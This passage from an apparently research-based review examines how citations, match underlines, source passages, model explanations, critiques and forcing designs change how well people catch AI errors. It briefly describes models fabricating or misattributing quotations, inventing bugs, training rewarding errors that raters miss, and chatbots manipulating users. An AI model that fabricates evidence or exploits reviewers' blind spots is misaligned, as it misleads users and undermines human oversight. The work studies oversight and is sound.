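A simple formula shows how the two effects of citations combine. Let o be the share of wrong answers for which the checker opens the source, and g the gain in her detection rate when she does. Let s be the loss in her detection rate when she leaves the source unopened and the citation reassures her. Compared with showing the same answers without citations,

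change in detection rate = o × g − (1 − o) × s

Suppose the clerk opens the source for 10% of wrong answers, and doing so raises her detection rate on those answers by 40 points. Her overall detection rate then rises by 4 points. But if the unopened citations lower her detection rate on the other 90% by more than about 4.4 points, she catches fewer errors than she would without citations. If she opens the source for only 1% of wrong answers, a loss of about 0.4 points on the rest cancels the gain.

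Neither experiment measured s, because they didn't record whether people accepted wrong answers. Time pressure probably makes the balance worse, since a hurried checker opens fewer sources but still sees the citations.

### Underlines that show whether a quotation matches its source

A program can check whether the words of a quotation appear in the source, so the reader does not have to search for them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, used such a check to underline quotations in an AI assistant's answers in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak one.

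Twenty-six creative professionals, including film-makers, journalists and game designers, used the assistant to develop stories about climate change. Each used it for 20 minutes with the underlines and 20 minutes without. Both versions had numbered citations that opened the source. The version with underlines also let people click a quotation to go straight to the passage, and included a three-dimensional map of the documents.

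| Average per person | Without underlines | With underlines |
|---|---|---|
| Times they pointed at a citation or underline | 3.46 | 21.35 |
| Sources opened | 1.77 | 2.58 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.58 | 5.11 |
| Ease of verification, out of 7 | 5.19 | 5.38 |

The increases in pointing and trust were statistically significant, but the increases in sources opened (p = 0.256) and ease of verification were not.

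The sixfold rise in pointing overstates how much more people checked. In the version with underlines, 525 of the 555 instances of pointing were at the underlines, which the other version didn't have. The remaining 30 were at the numbered citations, compared with about 90 in the version without underlines. People seem to have largely switched from the citations to the underlines.

The study also found that brief views of sources (under 30 seconds) rose significantly, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. But for the version without underlines, the reported brief and longer views total only 0.97 per person, although people opened 1.77 sources on average. If the missing views were mostly brief, the true increase was much smaller.

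The colours did direct attention. The 18 participants pointed at each poorly matched quotation 3.24 times on average, compared with 0.86 times for each well-matched one. The warnings were also accurate. The researchers reviewed all 84 quotations underlined in yellow or red and found that 79 (94%) were wrong. The assistant had made up 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and presented 6 paraphrases as quotations. By comparison, 51% of the claims that SpanUQ would mark are wrong. A program can tell much more easily whether words appear in a document than whether a claim is true.

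The researchers didn't review the 1,256 quotations with green underlines, so the share of faulty quotations that the colours caught is unknown. A green underline also shows only that the words match, and the property-rights statement from the quiz would have got one. One participant said that a confidence score of 100% increased their trust, which is reasonable for a quotation's wording but not for its truth.

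The study's main limitation is that it doesn't report how many of the 79 wrong quotations participants noticed or kept out of their stories, so we can't tell from the rise in trust whether they relied on the assistant more appropriately. We also can't separate the effect of the colours from that of the direct links or the map, though only six people clicked on the map.

Both versions had the same time limit, so the study doesn't show how time pressure changes the effect of the underlines. Four participants said that lack of time had limited their checking, and that with more time they would have read the source documents, searched the web or verified particular facts.

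### Search results and false statements

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of requiring people to look at outside evidence. Their 560 participants each rated the accuracy of nine answers from language models. Three were correct, three contained a small error and three an obvious one. In one set of answers, the small error was a false warning about blocked intestines, and the obvious error was a claim that the reader might feel a sudden urge to tell jokes.

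One group saw only the answers. Another also saw pictures of the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a Google search, using a query the researchers had already typed in, and upload a screenshot of the results. The study describes no countdown for individual answers.

| Average accuracy rating, out of 5 | No results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
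| Answers with a small error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Answers with an obvious error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both groups with search results rated wrong answers significantly lower than the group with no results. Only people who searched for themselves also rated correct answers higher. The gap between ratings of correct answers and ratings of answers with a small error grew from 0.32 points without results to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 when people did the search. The results therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more suspicious of all answers.

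The ratings can't be converted directly into a detection rate, because participants never had to accept or reject an answer. Even after searching, they rated answers with small errors at 3.42, above the middle of the scale, and at that rating many people would probably still have accepted them.

The questions were also fairly easy to check, since about 91% of the sets of search results contained a correct answer. Someone with a question about an unusual lease might find nothing useful. Two-thirds of the answers contained errors, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than people using a model that is usually right. The own-search group also had to search, a step that a clerk with two minutes could skip.

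Searching raised people's confidence more reliably than it improved their judgment. When answers had small errors, people who searched for themselves were more confident than people who were given results (3.73 versus 3.57 out of 5), but both groups rated the errors about the same.

People rated the models lower when they had search results. On a combined score for qualities such as competence, reliability and helpfulness, people without results gave the models 3.55 out of 5, those supplied with results gave them 3.34, and those who searched gave them 3.33. A company that chose between designs by these scores would drop the search results, even though they helped people recognise errors.

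## Passages, explanations and critiques

A citation shows where the evidence is, but the checker still has to look it up. An interface can save that step by putting more text beside the answer, but the kind of text strongly affects how many errors people catch. In a 2026 experiment without a time limit, people who saw passages from the source caught about 81% of wrong answers, and people who saw a model's explanation caught about 40%.

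Suppose again that the clerk's lease requires ninety days' notice but the model answered sixty. The interface could show her clause 14, an explanation ("The lease sets a notice period of sixty days, so 2 November is right"), or a critique from a second model ("The answer gives sixty days, but clause 14 gives ninety").

With the clause in front of her, the clerk compares two numbers and decides for herself. An explanation gives her the result of the model's comparison, so the quickest thing left to judge is whether the text sounds competent. If the model misread the clause, its explanation will repeat the mistake in the same confident tone. A critique also includes a verdict, but it points to a particular fault, which she can confirm or dismiss by reading one clause. If the model has invented the fault, she loses the time she spends checking it.

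### The CSIRO experiment

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared a full document, passages and explanations. They recruited 162 people in the United States, 54 for each format, and each checked 15 answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The five answers for each article covered the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

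On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The model, GPT-OSS 20B, got every answer right at first, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones. For example, in an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct main finding was that leaving carrion out for predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. The wrong version was that feeding them raised breeding success by 35%.

One group could open the whole article as a searchable PDF. A second could open the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third could open an explanation that GPT-OSS 20B had generated with the article as input. None of the groups had a time limit.

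| | Full document | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Usefulness of the supporting text, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

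Neither accuracy nor confidence differed significantly between the groups. However, people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers when only 70% were correct. A designer who looked only at accuracy, speed and the questionnaire would miss this warning sign and choose the explanation.

### From accuracy and acceptance to detection

These figures are enough to work out the detection rate, D. Let h be the share of correct answers that people accepted. Then

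accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3D

acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − D)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes h:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3(2D − 1)

D = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

For the explanation group, D = 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6 = 0.405. Putting D back into the first line gives h = 0.981, so the false rejection rate is 1.9%. The same steps for the other groups give:

| | Full document | Three passages | Explanation |
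|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 73.7% | 80.7% | 40.5% |
| False rejection rate | 9.1% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

The paper's own tests fit these rates. The explanation group was significantly worse at judging wrong answers than the document group (by 1.18 standard deviations) and the passage group (by 1.78). The derived gaps are 33 and 40 points, so one standard deviation would be 28 or 23 points. Spreads of that size are plausible when each person judged only four or five wrong answers, and they mean the seven-point advantage of passages over the full document could easily be chance.

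The derivation assumes that exactly 30% of the answers each group judged were wrong. If the share was 28% or 32%, the explanation group's detection rate would still be 40% or 41%, but its false rejection rate could be from 0.5% to 3.3%, which makes the group's sensitivity less certain.

On these figures, sensitivity was about the same in all three groups, and the explanation mainly made people much less willing to call an answer wrong. If the detection and false rejection rates stayed the same, explanations would give the highest accuracy of the three formats once more than about 82% of answers were correct, even though people would still miss 60% of the errors. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a false rejection, explanations do better than the full document only when more than about 96% of answers are correct.

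### What the explanations were asked to do

The researchers prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", so it wrote justifications for wrong answers as well as right ones. Participants were told that "a different AI will check the answer", but the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and the researchers had not asked it to check anything. Participants therefore had some reason to trust the explanations, which they took for an independent check.

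The model didn't always follow instructions. For some wrong answers, it generated an explanation of why the answer was incorrect, and the researchers kept these explanations. People may have caught many of the errors because of them. If 30% of the wrong answers had come with such an explanation, for example, and people had caught all of those, they would have caught only 15% of the rest.

The results also cover only people who looked at the supporting text. Irons and colleagues excluded articles that a participant finished in under 30 seconds, and articles for which the participant never opened the PDF or opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. In an office, some checkers would not look at the supporting text, so detection rates would probably be lower.

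The times also need careful interpretation, because they cover only correct judgments. In the explanation group, people were accepting a correct answer in about 85% of these judgments, compared with about 71% in the passage group. The 25.4 seconds therefore mostly measures how long people took to approve a good answer, and is a poor guide to how long they took to catch a bad one.

### Simple and synthesised answers

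Some of the five details were harder to check than others. The location and technology are short facts that a reader can find in one place, while the threats, main finding and recommendations are lists or summaries that may draw on several parts of the article. Irons and colleagues compared these two types of answer in an exploratory analysis.

For simple answers, the three groups were about equally accurate. For synthesised answers, people with the full document were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08).

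People given explanations accepted more of the synthesised answers than people given the document, and people given passages accepted fewer. The lower rate with passages may be due to how the software chose them. It used the answer as the search query and matched words rather than meaning. If an answer summarised an article in different words, or listed five threats from five paragraphs, the three best matches might not contain all the evidence. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject what they couldn't confirm, which would also explain why passages produced the most false rejections.

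The clerk would face the same problem if the interface showed her clause 14 but not a later clause that changes the notice period for tenants in their first year. She makes the judgment herself, but from passages the software selects. A link to the whole lease would let her look further when the passages are not enough. The experiment didn't test passages combined with a link to the full source, since the passage and explanation groups could not open the article.

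### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most chatbots explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of explanations and links by including them in some answers and not others. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population. They saw an AI's answer to each question, and half of these answers were right. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and the paper mentions no time limit.

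If choosing a different answer from Theta's counts as rejecting it, the results were:

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| False rejection rate | 32.8% | 21.8% | 26.6% | 20.1% |
| Average time | 58 seconds | 64 seconds | 79 seconds | 82 seconds |

The explanation lowered the rates of both detection and false rejection, as in the CSIRO experiment, although detection fell much less. Sources raised detection and lowered false rejection, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When people saw both the explanation and the sources, most of the gain in detection from the sources disappeared.

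Detection was low in every version because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones, and people who saw only an answer accepted more of the wrong ones. The comparisons between versions are therefore more informative than the detection rates.

People rated how well each response justified its answer. For responses with explanations but no sources, the ratings were 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so a checker could not tell right answers from wrong ones by how good the explanation seemed.

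Participants accepted most wrong answers even when they opened a source, although the links generally led to accurate and relevant pages. They caught 37.0% of wrong answers when they opened at least one source, 24.2% when they opened none, and 19.5% when no sources were provided. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Participants chose when to click and may have done so on harder questions, so the true benefit of clicking could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest. There was no sign that unopened sources made people accept more errors, although that remains a risk with citations.

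Some explanations revealed that the answer was wrong. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People caught 30.3% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent, so they missed most of the errors in both cases. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may also have been easier.

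Asking the model for more text doesn't seem to be a good substitute for evidence. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions, then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. They submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Arguments for both sides

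One possible remedy for a one-sided explanation is to show the other side too. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* tested this in 2023 with 80 people, 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged 20 claims about facts in Wikipedia, half of them false, with no time limit. The claims came from a game in which players write statements to fool each other.

One group saw only the claims. Another saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant. A third saw a paragraph in which ChatGPT used those ten paragraphs to judge whether the claim was true and explained why. A fourth saw two ChatGPT paragraphs, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw both the ten Wikipedia paragraphs and the explanation shown to the third group.

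ChatGPT's one-sided explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged a claim correctly when that verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |
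| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People who saw only ChatGPT's explanation caught 35% of its wrong verdicts, fewer than they would have caught by guessing. This is close to the 40% in the CSIRO experiment, even though the prompt here neutrally asked ChatGPT whether the claim was true. The instruction to justify the answer may therefore not be the only reason people caught so few errors in the CSIRO experiment.

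Across all the claims, the explanation and passage groups were almost equally accurate, at 74% and 73%. The explanation group was 8 points more accurate than the passage group on claims where the explanation was right, but 19 points less accurate where it was wrong. With those differences, the two groups would be equally accurate overall if about 70% of the explanations were right.

Showing arguments for and against a claim raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where the one-sided explanation had been wrong. But where it had been right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because people now had to choose between two fluent arguments. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. People were shown a correct argument that he ranked fifth, and another that only repeated that he ranked third and attributed this to Wikipedia. A reader can't tell which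 to believe without seeing the Wikipedia page.

Judging by their comments, people went by which side seemed more convincing in about 42% of cases. In another 27%, they went by the fact that both paragraphs supported the same verdict, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was given. A model that argued better would remove this second clue. People did not do significantly better with two-sided arguments than with the passages alone on either type of claim.

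People who saw both the explanation and the passages took as long as people who saw only the passages. On claims where the explanation was wrong, people scored 43% with both and 54% with only the passages. That difference is uncertain with 16 people per group, but it is in the same direction as the result from Kim and colleagues, in which an explanation cancelled much of the benefit of sources.

The amount of evidence also affects how quickly people can check a claim. The ten paragraphs averaged 188 words each, or nearly 1,900 words per claim, which is more than most people can read in two minutes. In the CSIRO study, people needed only 33 seconds with three paragraphs. Fewer passages take less time but are more likely to leave out necessary evidence. Even with ten, the search missed some of it for 18.5% of the claims. ChatGPT's explanations were right for 68% of those claims, compared with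 80% of the others, so incomplete search results can mislead both the reader and the model.

### Evidence that is one click away

People may open evidence more readily when it is in the same window. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check. Each claim came with a true-or-false prediction from a language model and two evidence documents that opened on the same screen. Half the predictions were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the prediction or do more research. After five minutes the evidence and explanations disappeared, and people had to decide.

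The time limit was probably too long to put much pressure on participants. On average, sessions took about 30 minutes, including instructions and questionnaires, so participants spent less than four minutes per claim.

Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. People usually open far fewer when the evidence is behind an outside link. The task may have encouraged people to open them, since there were only two documents and participants knew their job was to check.

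One group saw an explanation of the prediction, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the third saw only the prediction and a certainty percentage. The explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the predictions. Overall, participants used 73.4% of the correct predictions and 35.7% of the wrong ones. They therefore caught at most 64.3% of the errors, because they could also choose more research when they were unsure.

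People read less when they had an explanation: 55% and 57% of the groups with explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of the group without one. Many people seem to have treated the explanation as a summary that made the second document unnecessary. This did little harm here, but it could do more if the second document contains the contrary evidence.

In early trials without a time limit, participants concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI's output. The researchers then added a time limit and asked participants whether they would use the AI's prediction, rather than whether the claim was true. In two further trials, participants paid more attention to the AI. This is consistent with time pressure shifting attention from the evidence to the AI's prediction, but the support is weak because the trials involved five people and the researchers made both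 changes at once.

The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so people looked for other signs of quality. Some took statistics as evidence that a document was credible. Readers given a passage make their own judgment, but they can still base it on the passage's appearance.

### Critiques for people who rate models

Companies hire people to rate language models' answers, then train the models to write answers that get high ratings. Training may therefore reward a model for errors that raters miss, which can affect its later answers. These raters were among the first people to get critiques from a second model.

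OpenAI's 2024 system for this purpose was CriticGPT, described by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. It was a version of GPT-4 that read a question and some Python code written by ChatGPT, quoted parts of the code and commented on what was wrong with them. To train it, the researchers used seeded errors:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add subtle bugs and described each bug.
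2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractors rated the critiques, knowing which bugs a good one should mention.
4. Training made the model more likely to write critiques like those with high ratings.

CriticGPT caught many more of the deliberately inserted bugs than contractors did when they reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review, so haste was not the main reason they missed more bugs. They wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

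The models also reported many more bugs that did not exist and made more trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. They could balance these effects with a setting that controlled the length of CriticGPT's critiques, but they didn't know which balance was best for raters.

Contractors who wrote reviews with CriticGPT's help started with its comments already in the form. They often kept or deleted these comments, and less often added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of unassisted contractors and had fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but were no more thorough than CriticGPT's. The contractors mostly helped by removing false alarms, and they usually had to find any bug CriticGPT missed without help. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, a second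 contractor preferred the assisted review to an unassisted one more than 60% of the time.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. Other raters read the critiques that reported a problem and decided that 24% of them had found a serious fault. When raters rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they found comparable faults in 6%.

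Part of this difference arises because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out, which were probably worse than average. Some raters may also have believed in faults that weren't real. Nobody had planted errors in these answers, so there was no independent record of which were wrong. Raters rejected the other 76% of the critic's reports as unfounded or minor, so they looked at about four reports for each serious fault.

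### Fewer comments in a deployed reviewer

By December 2025 OpenAI was using a more capable code reviewer every day, and had tuned it to raise fewer false alarms even though it would miss some real bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that programmers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy. They give a formula for the value of showing a comment, which can be written as

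value = q × S − V − (1 − q) × F

Here q is the chance that the comment is correct, S is the trouble it saves if it is correct, V is the burden of checking it, and F is the extra harm of a false alarm. Suppose that catching a wrong notice period saves the clerk 30 minutes of later trouble, checking the comment takes her two minutes, and a false alarm wastes another minute. The comment is then worth showing if q is above about 10%. If the comment is about a misspelt name that would take four minutes to fix later, q has to be above 60%. A deadline raises V, since the two minutes for one comment may be all the time she has.

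The newer reviewer could read the rest of the project and run the code. In tests with GPT-5, these abilities helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms, so a reviewer with better evidence can improve on both sides of the trade-off.

Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which shows that many comments were useful. This figure doesn't measure how many comments were correct, because a programmer may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. It also doesn't measure the share of bugs the reviewer caught, because missed bugs produce no comment. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, but they give no figures. They also warn that teams could treat a review with no comments as a guarantee. Readers could treat unmarked text in an answer with uncertainty highlights the same way.

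Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite setting for automatic checks during training, where catching as many errors as possible matters more and no programmer has to read the false alarms. Human raters fall between these cases because their verdicts may be used in training, but the raters still have to read every comment.

### Google DeepMind's tests with human fact-checkers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated the parts of an AI fact-check to see which ones help. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Trained raters had already established which sentences were accurate. A model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, taking the most common verdict as final and the share of valid attempts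 that agreed with it as its confidence.

The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and online raters working alone were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority verdict of several raters 71.3%. Sending only these sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine forms of help, and a version without help, on sentences like these. Each version had about 72 raters, who worked in paid sessions with no stated limit per sentence and averaged roughly four minutes on each. For the 280 hard sentences, three of the versions compare as follows:

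| Help shown | Accuracy overall | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the model's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences: (69.8 − 0.605 × 86) / 0.395 ≈ 45. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people when the model was right but made them much less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Quotations also helped when the model was right, but they did no measurable harm when it was wrong. They were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy.

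This agrees with the CSIRO results on passages, and the task was harder here because the software had to find evidence on the whole web. Selecting the evidence also matters, since raters who saw the search results without the selected quotations scored 68.7%, hardly better than with no help. The problem with the verdicts persisted even though the interface told raters in several places that the AI could be wrong.

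In another version, raters saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They scored 64.9%, no better than without help, and showed no sign of overreliance. They may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as in any other version. The researchers had not trained the model to argue for a given side, so a model with that training might have helped more.

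When several raters given quotations judged each of the hard sentences and the model handled the rest, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. Some of this gain probably came from practice, because the raters given quotations worked later and the researchers let people from the earlier experiments take part again.

A further round with the same pool of raters supports that suspicion. Unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and the model and unassisted raters together reached 90.3%. Quotations no longer significantly helped raters on the hard sentences. Raters who saw the model's evidence, verdicts and confidence did significantly worse than raters who worked alone.

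## Order, delay and incentives: making people judge before they accept

In Google DeepMind's last round of tests, raters judged hard sentences better alone than when they could see the model's verdict. Designers who want to keep the verdict can change when people see it, or give them a stronger reason to check it. These measures often make people check more, but they improve final decisions less reliably, and most take time that a hurried checker doesn't have.

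### Judging before seeing the answer

The housing clerk could read the lease and work out a leaving date before the software shows her the model's answer of 2 November. If her date differs, she knows she has to resolve the difference. This order is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust too little.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this order with simulated criminal cases. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain each judged three defendants. For each case, they read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. A simulated AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The paper mentions no time limit.

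One group of 76 saw the AI's rating first and confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgment with the rating off the screen. The other 74 gave their own judgment first, then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. Everyone could choose a high, medium or low probability. In the third case, where the AI was wrong, the results were:

| | AI's rating first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
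| With the AI's rating on screen: correct | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| With the AI's rating on screen: chose "medium" | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| With the AI's rating on screen: accepted it | 19.7% | 13.5% |

People who judged first were much more accurate than the other group until they saw the wrong rating. Their accuracy then fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not significantly higher than the other group's. Few of them accepted the rating outright, but many settled on "medium". If not accepting the rating counts as detection, both groups had detection rates of at least 80%, but fewer than half of the people in each group replaced the wrong rating with the right one.

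The second experiment had 260 participants, clearer statements and nine cases, three of them with a wrong AI rating. People again judged better before seeing a wrong rating than after. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who hadn't yet seen the rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 28 among those who had. But with the AI's rating on screen, people who had judged first did only slightly better than the others. 31.3% of them were right in all three cases with a wrong rating, compared with 29.5% of the others.

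An office that asks for a first judgment should keep a record of it, since the checker may abandon a correct one after seeing the model's answer. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI for a second opinion and having another person or a committee settle disagreements. This takes more staff time, and the checker has already done the work the model was supposed to save.

The wrong ratings were also unusually easy to spot, because all the witnesses contradicted them. Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. They cite a report that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time.

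### Forced pauses and answers on request

An interface can also hold back the answer without asking for a judgment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested one design that made people wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion and another that hid it until they clicked a button. A third asked people to decide first and then let them revise their decision. All three are what they call cognitive forcing functions, designs meant to interrupt quick acceptance and make people think.

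The 199 participants were online workers who looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. For comparison, two simpler designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. These are the results for picking the ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
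|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did worse than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study can't show whether a pause works better than a button.

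Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing designs also made people reject some good suggestions. The AI was right on 75% of meals, so the averages imply that people's accuracy on its correct suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. On those rough figures, the forcing designs would not improve overall accuracy if the AI were right about 80% of the time or more. They could still be worth using where missing an error does more harm than rejecting a correct suggestion.

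Participants' dislike of being slowed down, a common objection to forcing designs, was mild on average. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the simpler ones 3.78, which was not a significant difference. They did find the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to do best on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues expect some people to resist such designs, and suggest using them only for the small share of decisions where they are likely to help most.

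Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the designs mainly help people who enjoy mental effort, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition. Among the half of participants with more of this trait, overreliance fell from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. They conclude that the designs mostly benefited the first group, who were already better at the task, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, correct choices of ingredient rose significantly in both groups, by 21 points in the first and 17 in the second. The gap between the groups was clearer when people also had to choose the best replacement. Only the first group liked the forcing designs significantly less than the simpler ones.

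Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on them, particularly among people low in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking.

A pause also leaves people to decide what to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried more specific prompts. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

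Overreliance was lowest among people asked to look for assumptions and highest among those asked to consider a failed step, a significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, and answering both questions did not help either. People still rated the question about a failed step as more helpful.

Another analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between participants, ranks the assumptions question lowest for accuracy instead of highest. It also reverses the ranking of tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong. If so, that analysis would favour the assumptions question over no question.

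### An editor that warns about new information

People may be more willing to stop and check if the interface tells them what to check and makes it easy. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, built an editor called InkSync that works in three steps:

1. A language model suggests changes inside the user's document and labels those that add new information.
2. The user can accept a labelled change, dismiss it or ask to verify it.
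3. If the user asks to verify it, the editor lists search queries that open in a search engine, and the user then decides whether the change is accurate.

The label separates new facts, which need checking, from changes to spelling or tone. It doesn't mean that the labelled change is probably wrong. The same model writes the change and the label, so a new fact that it fails to label gets no warning.

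In the test, 35 people had six minutes to adapt a travel company's email for a particular customer and destination. The researchers told the model to insert false details, so about half of its suggestions were wrong. People kept 23.4% of the wrong changes out of the email without the labels and queries, and 43.5% with them.

The paper's introduction reports a 44% reduction in accepted errors, but the number accepted per person fell from 2.3 to 1.7, or about 26%. The comparison also leaves out how many correct changes people rejected. If everyone worked without the labels first, as the order of tasks in the paper suggests, practice could explain part of the improvement.

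Checks took 44 seconds on average, and 80% took less than a minute. People made 2.1 checks each while editing, which at that speed would have taken about a quarter of their six minutes. Most of the 500 or more checks must therefore have come from a later task, in which participants audited an email that someone had already edited. That would be about 12 checks per person, which at 44 seconds each would take about nine minutes. The audit lasted only five or six minutes, so people must have had several checks open at once if the average held, and they probably spent less than 44 seconds working on each one.

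When people edited with the labels and someone then audited the result, the two stages together caught 73% of the wrong changes. The audit therefore found roughly half of the errors that editing had missed. It also needed a second block of time, which an office can find more easily when preparing a report than when a tenant is waiting on the phone.

### The option to say "I don't know"

A checker who can't tell whether an answer is right should be able to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on how AI advice affects whether people decline to answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline by leaving the answer blank or writing that they didn't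 know.

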